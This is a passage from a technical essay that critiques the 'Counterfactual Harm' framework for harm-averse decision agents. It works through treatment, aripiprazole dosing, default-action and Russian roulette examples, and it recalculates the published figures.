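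Assuming a smaller harm only raises the value of λ at which the agent stops treating. If the agent assumes that each treatment harms a share h of patients, it stops treating when λ exceeds 0.3/h. With h = 0.1, this threshold is 3, which is right for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1. With h = 0, the agent ignores harm and never refuses either treatment.

The fallback guarantees at least 1 + λ units of benefit per unit of harm only when a treatment is compared with the default, not when treatments are compared with each other. Richens and colleagues nonetheless describe it as enough to ensure the desired degree of harm aversion. When drug A saves 81% of patients and drug B saves 80%, the largest possible harm is 0.19 for drug A and 0.20 for drug B, so the agent ranks drug A higher at every λ. In the high-harm environment, drug A brings 6 more units of benefit and 5 more units of harm per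 100 patients than drug B. An agent with λ = 1 should require 10 more units of benefit to accept that much extra harm.

A designer who thinks no benefit can justify harming a patient would make λ extremely large. The cautious agent would then treat only if the upper bound on harm is zero, meaning either nobody survives the disease untreated or nobody dies with the treatment. Few real treatments would meet this condition. An agent that knew the true harm could follow the same principle and still prescribe treatment 1.

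Caution of this kind has little downside when each person's fate is certain. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital could kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Taking them would do one unit of harm and five of benefit, so an agent with λ above 4 leaves Billy alone. The agent needs no counterfactual knowledge beyond the outcome of each action. Billy is certain to die if his organs are taken and to live if they aren't, so the upper bound on harm equals the true harm. The drugs are harder to judge because the same survival rate can result from different numbers of people being harmed.

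Richens and colleagues note that further assumptions can tighten the bound. Doctors who know that treatment 1 either cures the disease or leaves it unchanged can set its harm to zero, and the agent will then always prefer it to no treatment. For outcomes with only two values, Koch and Imai give a similar monotonicity condition that makes every counterfactual loss additive, so trial data are enough to compare policies. In the medical example, though, the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works, because the two treatments have identical survival rates.

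### Recording the cause of death

A designer might object that the examples record too little. Treatment 2 kills patients through an allergic reaction, and doctors can often recognise such a reaction. If they record allergic deaths separately from deaths from the disease, the two treatments no longer have the same outcome statistics. The designer can then use a fixed objective that gives 1 for survival, 0 for a death from the disease and −c for an allergic death.

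This works well in the opening example. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.2c, so the agent prescribes treatment 1 for any positive c. It still does so if the allergy shifts between patients who would have lived untreated and those who would have died, as long as 80% of patients survive under either treatment. Better records can therefore prevent some of the harm that an agent trained only on survival would do.

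Allergic reactions kill 20% of patients given treatment 2, but the treatment's counterfactual harm depends on how many of those patients would have lived untreated. Suppose treatment 1 is unavailable and λ is 2.

| Allergic patients who would have lived untreated | Allergic deaths | Expected harm of treatment 2 | Harm-penalised utility of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
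| All | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Giving no treatment scores 0.5, so a harm-averse agent should give treatment 2 in the top two cases and refuse it in the bottom one. An agent with a fixed penalty c gives treatment 2 in all three cases if c is below 1.5 and refuses it in all three if c is above 1.5. To match the true harm, the penalty would have to be 0, 1 and 2 in turn, but nothing in the recorded deaths would justify changing it.

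The cause of death doesn't help with drugs A and B either. If each drug kills only the patients who are allergic to it, doctors would record 20 allergic deaths per 100 patients for either drug in every environment.

The cause on a death certificate can also understate a drug's harm. If a drug weakens some patients so that they die of a disease they would otherwise have survived, doctors may record these as deaths from the disease. To make the record match counterfactual harm, doctors would have to identify which of the dead patients would have recovered without the drug. An objective could then deduct λ for each of those deaths, but it would rely on the doctors' answer to the counterfactual question.

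The objection is stronger if harm depends on who or what killed the patient, as in cases of pre-emption like the theft of Bob's golf clubs. On this view, all 20 allergic deaths count as harm, whether or not the disease would have killed the same patients. Path-specific harm also gives 20. For treatment 2, an agent could learn this kind of harm from recorded causes of death.

Even so, the records would not be enough to determine how harmful each treatment is on Beckers and colleagues' account, which counts a death after treatment 1 as harm if treatment 2 would have saved the patient. Their figure of 16% assumes that the effects of the two treatments are independent. The figure would be zero if the same patients would die under either treatment, and 20% if no patient would die under both. In all three cases, the records would show 20 deaths from the disease after treatment 1 and 20 allergic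 deaths after treatment 2.

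## Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

The medical and investment examples use invented numbers. *Counterfactual Harm* also applies its method to one set of real trial results, for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The task is to choose a daily dose, and the default is zero.

The data come from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combines five randomised trials with 1,581 patients in total. The trials compared aripiprazole at doses between 2 and 30 mg a day with a placebo in people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. The outcome is the improvement in points on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which Richens and colleagues use as the utility. The scale has 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7, so totals run from 30 to 210.

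### The dose-response curve

Crippa and Orsini estimated the average improvement over placebo at a dose of a milligrams as:

d = 0.937a − 1.156f(a)

The first term is a straight line and the second bends it downwards. The function f is a cubic spline, which means that it consists of cubic pieces joined smoothly at chosen doses. Here the pieces meet at 10 mg:

f(a) = a³/900, for doses up to 10 mg

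f(a) = [a³ − 1.5(a − 10)³]/900, for doses from 10 to 30 mg

The curve peaks at 19.3 mg, where f is 6.65 and the average improvement is therefore 18.08 − 7.68 = 10.40 points. The improvement is about 8.1 points at 10 mg and 8.8 at 30 mg. None of the trials tested 19.3 mg, so the estimate relies on the shape of the curve between 15 and 20 mg.

To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues need a structural causal model, so they make the two coefficients random:

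Y_a = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀

Here θ₁ is normally distributed with mean 0.937 and variance 0.03, and θ₂ is normally distributed with mean −1.156 and variance 0.10. The two are assumed to be independent for simplicity. The last term, ε₀, is the remaining noise in the outcome.

The counterfactual assumption is that a patient has the same θ₁, θ₂ and ε₀ at every dose. When we compare a dose with no drug, ε₀ therefore cancels, which leaves θ₁a + θ₂f(a). This difference has a mean of d and a standard deviation of:

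s = √(0.03a² + 0.10f(a)²)

At 19.3 mg, s is √(11.17 + 4.42) = 3.95 points.

### Harm when outcomes are normally distributed

We can write the drug's effect on a patient as d + sε, where ε is a standard normal variable. The patient does worse than with no drug if ε is below −d/s, and the shortfall is then −d − sε. Averaging the shortfall over those values of ε gives:

expected harm = ∫ (−d − sε) φ(ε) dε, from −∞ to −d/s

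= s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

This is the formula behind the harm figures for Alice's investment, with the same φ and Φ. The first term of the result comes from integrating −sε and the second from integrating −d. (The published version, Theorem 5, uses the error function instead of Φ, but it is the same formula.)

Theorem 5 also allows the default outcome to vary, as Alice's return did. It assumes that each action's outcome equals a mean plus σ(a) × ε. Because ε is the same for every action, s is the absolute difference between the two standard deviations.

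The formula also works for other jointly normal outcomes if s is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes. But using the same ε for both outcomes makes that standard deviation as small as the two outcome distributions allow. Theorem 5 therefore gives the smallest harm compatible with those distributions.

### A slightly lower dose

An agent that ignores harm chooses 19.3 mg. With a harm aversion of λ = 10, the best dose is about 18.7 mg, and with λ = 100 it is 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues consider such a large λ appropriate because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm.

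They also report that a dose below 19.3 mg can halve the expected harm while losing 0.2% of the improvement, and that a still lower dose can cut the harm by 90% while losing 2%. Recalculating from the published parameters gives doses of about 18.3 and 16.3 mg.

| Daily dose | Average improvement | Expected harm | Patients worse off than with no drug | Score at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 | 0.42% | 9.88 |
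| 18.3 mg | 10.38 | 0.0026 | 0.24% | 10.12 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.12% | 10.19 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 0.06% | 10.14 |

The lower doses lose little because the curve is almost flat near its top. Harm falls much faster in percentage terms because it comes from the far tail of a normal distribution. A patient is worse off at 19.3 mg only if the drug's effect is more than 2.6 standard deviations below average, and at 16.3 mg only if it is more than 3.2 below.

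### What a 90% cut is worth

The 90% reduction that Richens and colleagues report is relative to the harm at 19.3 mg, which is only 0.0052 points. In their model, about four patients in 1,000 would do worse on 19.3 mg than with no drug, by an average of 1.2 points. They conclude from the example that ignoring harm "will often result in extreme harm values", but the agent that ignores harm in this example causes very little.

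Across 1,000 patients, reducing the dose to 16.3 mg would prevent 4.7 points of harm and lose about 208 points of improvement. An agent would accept this only if its harm aversion were above 44. Even the smaller reduction to 17.3 mg would require a harm aversion of about 23. The more cautious physicians in Cohen and Pauker's survey had an average harm aversion of about 0.9, which would lower the dose by less than 0.1 mg.

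Patients and doctors are unlikely to notice differences this small. In *Assessment of the Minimum Clinically Important Difference in Symptoms and Functions*, Si, Shi and colleagues (2021) studied Chinese patients with acute schizophrenia who took an antipsychotic other than aripiprazole. They estimated that the smallest improvement in a patient's score that matters clinically is between 14 and 31.5 points, depending on the method used.

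Side effects are a better reason to prescribe less than 19.3 mg. They become more common at higher doses, but the utility in the example leaves them out because it is the symptom score alone. Crippa and Orsini point out that about 10.4 mg achieves 80% of the maximum improvement and might avoid some side effects.

Newer evidence suggests that patients lose even less by taking a lower dose. Furukawa, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, pooled 12 aripiprazole studies, which had 3,228 participants in total. They found that the benefit levels off between 8 and 12 mg and that 10.2 mg achieves 95% of the maximum. The exact dose is uncertain, because the plateau ranged from 10 to 20 mg when they joined the pieces of the spline at different doses. An agent that counted side effects could use these averages to choose a lower dose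 without a counterfactual model.

### Variation between patients or uncertainty about the average

Richens and colleagues treat the variances of 0.03 and 0.10 as differences between patients, but Crippa and Orsini had no data on individual patients. They fitted a curve to each of five trials, using the average outcome and standard deviation for each group, and then combined the curves.

Crippa and Orsini's method does include random effects, but these allow the true curve to differ between trials, for example because the trials recruited different kinds of people. The variances of 0.03 and 0.10 measure how uncertain the combined curve is, not how much the trials differ. Crippa and Orsini use them to calculate the combined curve's confidence intervals.

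The "expected harm" of 0.0052 points therefore reflects, at most, the risk that 19.3 mg is worse than placebo on average, not the harm to individual patients. If more trials halved both variances, it would fall below 0.0001 points, even if the drug kept harming the same people.

The figure also overstates the risk to the average. The estimates of the two coefficients are not independent, because a curve that starts more steeply must also bend more to fit the same results. Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05, and Richens and colleagues leave it out. With the covariance, the standard deviation is:

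s = √(0.03a² + 0.10f(a)² − 0.10 × a × f(a))

At 19.3 mg, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points instead of 3.95. The published 95% confidence interval for the maximum improvement confirms that 3.95 is too large. Crippa and Orsini report 7.5 to 13.3 points, whereas a standard deviation of 3.95 would imply 2.7 to 18.1.

Restoring the covariance reduces the calculated harm at 19.3 mg to less than a billionth of a point. Even an agent with λ = 100 would then choose almost the same dose as one that ignores harm. The drop in dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg therefore comes from leaving out a covariance that the source reports.

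### How much the drug's effect might vary

Aripiprazole may still harm many patients. In the five trials, the standard deviation of improvement within each group was between 18 and 29 points. But patients can vary this much without the drug affecting them differently, since some would improve or worsen anyway.

Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 23 points, with or without the drug, and the drug raises the average by 10.4. If every patient gains exactly 10.4 points, the expected harm is zero. If each patient's outcome with the drug is independent of their outcome without it, the standard deviation of the gains, s, is 32.5 points and the expected harm is 8.4 points. The trials would give the same results in both cases.

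McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, tried to estimate the variation from 66 trials of various antipsychotics. They treat a patient's improvement on a drug as the improvement the patient would have had on placebo plus the effect of the drug. The variances are then related by:

variance on drug = σ_P² + σ_T² + 2ρσ_Pσ_T

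Here σ_P is the standard deviation of improvement on placebo, σ_T is the standard deviation of the drug's effect, and ρ is the correlation between improvement on placebo and the drug's effect.

If patients vary as much on the drug as on placebo, the equation has two solutions. Either σ_T is zero, meaning the drug has the same effect on everyone, or σ_T equals −2ρσ_P, which is possible if patients who would improve more on placebo tend to gain less from the drug. For example, if ρ is −0.32 and the standard deviation on placebo is 21 points, the second solution gives a σ_T of 13.4 points.

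The value of −0.32 is McCutcheon and colleagues' most cautious estimate of the correlation. They obtained it by using one trial's individual records to predict each patient's drug effect from age, sex and initial severity. Across all the trials, this correlation gives a standard deviation of 13.5 points for the drug's effect. They also followed patients who switched from placebo to an active drug, and from these they obtained a correlation of −0.62 and a standard deviation of 23.3 points.

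The second estimate is probably too high. It compares the change before the switch with the change after it, and both use the score at the switch. If that score is too low by chance, the patient appears to have improved more on placebo and less on the drug, which makes the correlation more negative than it should be.

If the average gain is 10.4 points and the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 13.5, the expected harm is 1.7 points, over 300 times the figure from the dose-response model. With a standard deviation of 23.3, the expected harm is 5.0 points. If the effect is the same for everyone, the harm is zero.

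Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same trials. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, describe an earlier analysis that found responses varied less with antipsychotics than with placebo. The 2022 reanalysis of the same 17,202 patients found that responses varied more with the drugs, mainly because it made a different assumption about how placebo responses and drug effects are related.

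The choice of dose depends on how this variation changes with the dose, which the estimate of 13.5 doesn't show. If the standard deviation is 13.5 at every dose above zero, harm among those doses is lowest where the average improvement is highest, at 19.3 mg. A harm-averse agent would then prescribe 19.3 mg, or nothing if λ exceeded about 6. If the standard deviation instead rises in proportion to the dose and reaches 13.5 at 19.3 mg, an agent with λ = 1 would choose about 16 mg.

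In both cases, an agent with λ = 100 would prescribe nothing. That value produced a modest change of dose in the published example only because the calculated harm was so small.

### The shift and the risk-averse agent

Richens and colleagues also use the dose-response model to show how an interventional objective can fail after an outcome shift. Their example is again a mean-variance agent, with β as the weight on the variance. In the original model, outcomes vary more at higher doses, so this agent chooses a lower dose too. With β at about 0.05, it chooses 17.3 mg, the same dose as the harm-averse agent with λ = 100.

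The shift adds another noise term to the model:

Y_a = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀ + η(10 − 0.5a)

Here η is a standard normal variable. The noise it adds shrinks as the dose rises, from a standard deviation of 10 points without treatment to 1.5 points at 17 mg and 0.35 at 19.3 mg. The noise doesn't change the average improvement at each dose, so 19.3 mg still has the highest expected utility.

The mean-variance agent now chooses a dose between 16.7 mg, where the variance is lowest, and 19.3 mg. With β at about 0.48, for example, it chooses 17 mg. Richens and colleagues state that for every positive β, the agent's dose has lower expected utility and does more harm than 19.3 mg, which would make it strictly harmful. They write that this is "simple to check" but give no harm figures.

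The equation implies the opposite about harm if η is separate from the other noise, as it is written. A patient has the same η with and without the drug, so their gain from the drug is:

θ₁a + θ₂f(a) − 0.5aη

The standard deviation of this gain is √(s² + 0.25a²), where s is the standard deviation in the original model, again without the covariance. It is 9.13 points at 17 mg and 10.43 at 19.3 mg. The harm formula gives 0.59 points at 17 mg and 0.87 at 19.3 mg, so the risk-averse agent chooses the less harmful dose.

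For example, a patient with η = 2 would, without treatment, improve by 20 points more than the average untreated patient. At 19.3 mg, the extra noise contributes only 0.7 points to this patient's outcome. The drug adds 10.4 points on average but removes 19.3 points of improvement that the patient would have had anyway. A dose of 17 mg removes 17 points.

The published verdict does hold if all the noise except ε₀ comes from a single variable. The outcome is then the average improvement plus ε₀ and ε times:

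σ(a) = √(s² + (10 − 0.5a)²)

The recalculated σ is 10 with no drug, 3.65 at 17 mg and 3.96 at 19.3 mg. Theorem 5 uses the differences from 10, which are 6.35 and 6.04, so the choice of noise model reverses the comparison.

| | 17 mg | 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement | 10.28 | 10.40 |
| Standard deviation of the outcome, excluding ε₀ | 3.65 | 3.96 |
| Expected harm with η as a separate variable | 0.59 | 0.87 |
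| Expected harm with one noise variable | 0.14 | 0.10 |

With one noise variable, harm falls steadily between 16.7 and 19.3 mg, so the mean-variance agent's choice is strictly harmful for every positive β. With separate noise variables, harm rises with the dose above 16.7 mg, so any other dose with at least the same average improvement does more harm than the agent's choice. The choice is therefore never strictly harmful.

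The published conclusion may come from merging the noise terms to apply Theorem 5. Richens and colleagues merge the noise from θ₁ and θ₂ in the original model. That doesn't change the distribution of the drug's effect, because both terms vanish when the dose is zero. The extra noise in the shifted model is largest at zero dose, so merging it with the rest changes the joint distribution of a patient's outcomes with and without the drug.

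Defining the shift with a single noise variable from the start easily repairs the example. The two versions have the same outcome distribution at every dose, so no dose-finding trial could distinguish them. A mean-variance agent with β = 0.48 prescribes 17 mg in both, although 19.3 mg would do more harm than 17 mg in one version and less in the other.

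## The same treatments judged against a different default

People who agree on every equation in a causal model can still disagree about harm if they measure it against different default actions. In the examples so far, the default has been to do nothing, whether that meant giving no treatment, leaving the investment alone or prescribing a dose of zero. Measured against no treatment, treatment 1 is harmless and treatment 2 is harmful, even though they have the same survival rate. If treatment 2 is the default, the ranking reverses.

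### Counting harm against each default

The expected harm of an action is still the share of patients who would live under the default and die under the action. Patients also have the same three independent traits: 50% are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who are both robust and allergic. Compared with treatment 1, it harms the allergic patients who would have lived with treatment 1, who make up 16% of all patients (80% of the 20% who are allergic). Under this default, giving no treatment also causes harm, to the 30% of patients who are neither robust nor resistant (0.5 × 0.6).

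If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 harms the patients who die of the disease after treatment 1 but are not allergic. These patients are resistant, not robust and not allergic, and they make up 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. Giving no treatment harms everyone who is neither robust nor allergic, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Choice of a harm-averse agent |
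|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10% | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0 | 16% | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0 | Treatment 2 |

The last column holds for every positive harm aversion λ. For example, with treatment 2 as the default, the harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for treatment 2, 0.8 − 0.16λ for treatment 1 and 0.5 − 0.4λ for no treatment.

Each treatment harms 16% of patients relative to the other. These figures must be equal because the two treatments have the same survival rate. If treatment 2 harms a patient relative to treatment 1, then treatment 1 benefits that patient relative to treatment 2, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in survival, which is zero here. A direct comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer either treatment, and the agent prefers whichever one its designer made the default.

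Which actions are strictly harmful also depends on the default. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when the default is no treatment or treatment 1, and treatment 1 is strictly harmful when the default is treatment 2. Withholding treatment is strictly harmful when either treatment is the default. A harm-averse agent never takes an action that is strictly harmful relative to its own default, so each of the three options is ruled out under some default.

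### An advantage for the standard treatment

Making the current treatment the default makes it harder to replace with a better one. Suppose treatment 2 is the default and λ is 1, so the agent requires at least two units of benefit for each unit of harm. Chemists then improve treatment 1 so that only 30% of patients are resistant to it and 85% survive. Relative to treatment 2, it benefits 17% of patients and harms 12%. The agent keeps prescribing treatment 2, and five more patients in every hundred die than would under treatment 1, although treatment 1 still harms nobody relative to no treatment.

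The agent switches only when treatment 1 saves about 89% of patients. If treatment 1 is the default and chemists improve treatment 2 by making the allergy rarer, treatment 2 also has to save about 89% before the agent switches to it.

Richens and colleagues note that the default can also be a policy that chooses at random. If such a policy is used to represent doctors who disagree, the agent favors the treatment that most of them prescribe, whatever their reasons. Suppose the doctors' choices have nothing to do with the patients' hidden traits. If half of doctors prescribe each treatment, the expected harm of either treatment is half of 16%, or 8%, and the agent is indifferent. If 60% prescribe treatment 2, the expected harm is 9.6% for treatment 1 and 6.4% for treatment 2, so the agent prefers treatment 2.

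### How the paper chooses a default

Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question. Their "harm query" needs a causal model, a utility function and a default, and it can also specify which causal paths to count. They argue that people who ask about harm usually have a comparison in mind, and illustrate this with variations on the two treatments. Their model gives the following figures for a patient who has died.

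| Case | Default they choose | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A patient receives treatment 1 and dies | No treatment | 0 |
| Guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor neglects to give it | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A bystander with no duty of care does not treat the patient | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor follows guidelines and gives treatment 2, which causes a fatal allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |

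The negligent doctor's figure is 0.6 because 30 of the 50 patients in a hundred who die untreated would have lived with treatment 1. The bystander fails the same kind of patient in the same way, yet the harm is zero. The only difference is that the doctor had a duty to treat. (Richens and colleagues add that the bystander's failure may still be morally reprehensible.)

Duty cannot always set the default, however. In the allergy case, the guidelines required treatment 2 and the doctor gave it, so a default based on duty would make the harm zero. Richens and colleagues instead use no treatment as the default, because they take the question to be about the harm of the drug itself, regardless of what doctors are expected to do. With treatment 1 as the default, the harm would be 0.8.

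Each of these choices is reasonable for someone judging a single case afterwards, but an agent needs a default before it acts. Suppose guidelines require treatment 2. If that is the agent's default, the harm measure detects neglect but not allergic deaths, and if the default is no treatment, the reverse is true.

Some applications have a more obvious default. For software that gives people a shortlist of answers, Straitouri and colleagues use the answer each person would have given alone. In medicine, Sawant and Stensrud use the existing standard of care. They also show that rankings can be circular when the default changes between comparisons.

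Li and colleagues use average outcomes to set the baseline. For any two actions, they count harm only under the one that does better on average. This removes the need to choose a baseline, but when two treatments are nearly equal, a small change in the data can switch which one counts as harmful. If 19% of patients are allergic, treatment 2 saves 81% and is counted as harming 15.2%. If 21% are allergic, treatment 2 saves 79%, and treatment 1 is counted as harming 15.8%. When the survival rates are exactly equal, the definition doesn't apply to either treatment.

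### Whether the default can do harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that, under the definition in *Counterfactual Harm*, a default chosen because it is the proper thing to do can never count as harmful. In the 2022 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, they use the case of the doctor and the rare allergic reaction to argue that doing what is "morally preferable" can cause harm by accident.

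Richens and colleagues give two replies. First, a morally preferable action can have positive harm under their definition. If treatment 1 is unavailable, treatment 2 may be the right choice because it saves more patients than leaving them untreated, but its harm is still 10%. Second, they claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, which is "trivially true", not that the default is harmless. They compare this with a trial in which the control group receives the same treatment, so the treatment's effect is zero.

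The first reply succeeds against the 2022 wording, and the 2024 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* refers to a "perfectly reasonable default action" instead. That version also contains an objection that is harder to answer. The notion of a default is of little use if an analyst may choose any action as the default, but Richens and colleagues never explain what makes a default legitimate. They set out to determine whether an agent's actions caused harm, but their definition covers only whether the actions caused harm relative to a chosen alternative.

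The second reply is correct about measurement, since a trial comparing a drug with itself would show no effect even if the drug worked. But the analogy with trials fails when an agent uses the measure to choose between actions. Changing the control group changes every treatment effect by the same amount, so it never changes which treatment looks best. For example, treatments 1 and 2 both have an effect of 0.3 compared with no treatment and zero compared with treatment 2. Changing the default changes harm by different amounts for different actions, so it can reverse their ranking, as it does here.

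The default's harm score of zero is therefore trivial in a description of harm, but it gives the default a substantial advantage when an agent's objective penalizes harm. This matters for Richens and colleagues' examples of a health assistant and of treating depression, where the default is the standard treatment rule. If that rule were treatment 2, the agent's score would include no penalty for the patients the drug kills.

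### Comparing each treatment with every alternative

Beckers and colleagues use a "default utility", a standard for how well off the person should be, instead of a default action. They ask whether an action caused an outcome worse than both this standard and what some alternative would have produced. Since good treatments exist, they set the standard at being cured. They compare treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment all at once.

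This is how Beckers and colleagues arrive at a harm of 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. One of the eight kinds of patient, making up four of every 100 patients, is resistant, allergic and not robust, and dies whatever the doctor does. Under either treatment 20 patients die, including these four. The other 16 would have lived with some alternative. If a death counted as harm only when an alternative would have prevented it, both treatments would score 16%. Beckers and colleagues prefer treatment 1 only because they also count the four unavoidable deaths as harm when treatment 2 is the cause, since the drug kills those patients before the disease can.

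In this example, the ranking of the treatments doesn't depend on the default utility. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 halves both harm figures, to 8% and 10%. But the ranking does depend on which treatments are available. If treatment 2 did not exist, the harm of treatment 1 would fall from 16% to zero, even though its effect on each patient would be the same. Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for the patients whom only treatment 2 can save, but would not normally call it harmful.

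The choice of default utility can matter as much as the choice of default action. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a medicine that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures them or kills them. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, their definition gives an expected harm of 0.45 for the medicine and 0.05 for the surgery. (They print 0.5 and 0.1, which leaves out the comparison with the other option, but the medicine is still the more harmful choice.) If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery's expected harm is still 0.05. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

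### Harm and blame

Part of the dispute is about what "harm" should mean. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples against the rival definition, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob him but would be too afraid to if he were holding a club. Eve's robbery harms Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after it. But giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery, so the definition also implies that Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues think she merely failed to benefit him.

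*A Causal Analysis of Harm* accepts that keeping the clubs harmed Bob but denies that this makes Alice blameworthy, since a forest fire also causes harm without being to blame. On this view, Richens and colleagues confuse harm with moral responsibility, because they chose their default on the grounds that Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob the clubs.

That criticism fairly describes how they choose defaults, but a morally neutral measure may not be better for an agent. A designer who adds a harm penalty to an objective wants the agent to treat some losses as worse than others of the same size. If the penalty counts failing to prevent a robbery as harm in the same way as committing one, it no longer makes that distinction.

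The rival definition also has trouble with a case where no choice could help. An officer can try to rescue a drowning soldier, but one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The definition's test for causation lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are a general problem for definitions of causation, and they set the problem aside.

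### What holds for every default

Richens and colleagues state the impossibility theorem for any default action, not just doing nothing, and the default may vary with the context. In the example of drugs A and B, we could replace "no treatment" with an older drug that saves half of patients. Every number in the three environments would stay the same, and an agent that had to choose between the two newer drugs from trial results would fail in the same way. The gaps in the published statement would also remain, including the one for agents that always take the default.

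The result does not extend to every possible baseline, though. Suppose we compare each patient's outcome with the best outcome that any available action would have given that patient. The expected harm is then:

expected harm of a = E[best utility available to the patient] − E[U | a]

The first term is the same for every action, so ranking actions from least to most harmful is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest expected utility. Subtracting λ times this harm never changes the agent's choice, and an ordinary utility maximiser never takes a strictly harmful action. In the medical example, the harm is 16% for each treatment and 46% for no treatment, which adds no information beyond the survival rates.

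This baseline isn't a default action, because nobody can give each patient the best treatment without knowing the patient's hidden traits. It still shows that the need for counterfactual knowledge comes partly from the choice of baseline. Richens and colleagues object that the rival account's definition of causation would rule out their impossibility theorem. That is a reason to keep the two notions of harm apart, but it isn't evidence that Richens and colleagues' notion is the right one.

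When an agent uses a default action, the choice of default can settle an ethical dispute before the agent considers any evidence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It can swerve into a safety fence and injure its driver, Bob, or alert him and let him try to avoid both the fence and the other car. Suppose the utility is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and that Bob would avoid both 60% of the time and otherwise hit the other car.

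Alerting Bob has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for driving into the fence. If the default is to carry on and hit the other car, neither option does harm, so the car alerts Bob. It also alerts him if alerting him is the default. But if the manufacturer makes driving into the fence the default, alerting Bob has an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With λ = 1, the score for alerting him falls to 0.4, and the car drives into the fence.

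## Russian roulette and tuberculosis: whether harm aversion is coherent

Some statisticians argue that giving extra weight to harm is incoherent because it can make an agent choose the deadlier of two options, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their objection applies even when everyone agrees on the causal model and the default is sensible, unlike the manufacturer's default that makes a car steer its driver into a fence.

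The usual test of coherence is a set of four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Completeness means the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option to the same gamble with B in place of A. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that no change in probability could make up for them. An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks options by the expected value of some utility function. An agent that violates them may be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money.

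### A safer gun that the agent refuses

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) imagine someone who has to play with a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet. The player may switch to a seven-chamber revolver, also with one bullet, which lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. The outcomes with the two guns are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Probability | Players out of 420 |
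|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 300 |
| Dies | Lives (saved by the switch) | 6/42 | 60 |
| Lives | Dies (killed by the switch) | 5/42 | 50 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 10 |

If all 420 players switch, 60 die instead of 70. Gelman and Mikhaeil then weight killing a player twice as heavily as saving one, with −1 point for each player killed and 0.5 for each player saved. Switching scores an average of 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21 per player, so under this rule players should keep the deadlier gun, which Gelman and Mikhaeil write makes no sense.

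The harm-penalised utility gives the same verdict. Let the six-chamber gun be the default, with a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death:

keep the six-chamber gun: 35/42

switch to the seven-chamber gun: 36/42 − λ × 5/42

Switching scores lower whenever 5λ is greater than 1, so the agent refuses the safer gun for any λ above 0.2. Gelman and Mikhaeil's double weight corresponds to λ = 1. At that value, the agent would also refuse guns with eight, nine or ten chambers, and would be indifferent about switching to one with eleven.

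Keeping the six-chamber gun is not strictly harmful, because it is the default. The guarantee against strictly harmful actions therefore still holds, but it does not prevent the agent from giving up survival to avoid harm.

The refusal also depends on assuming that the outcomes of the two games are independent. Suppose instead that a computer draws one random number between 0 and 1, and the player dies if it is below 1/6 in the old game or below 1/7 in the new one. Anyone who dies in the new game would also have died in the old one, so switching harms nobody and the agent accepts it at any λ. The probability of death in each game is unchanged, so a player who only wants to survive has no reason to care how the two outcomes are related.

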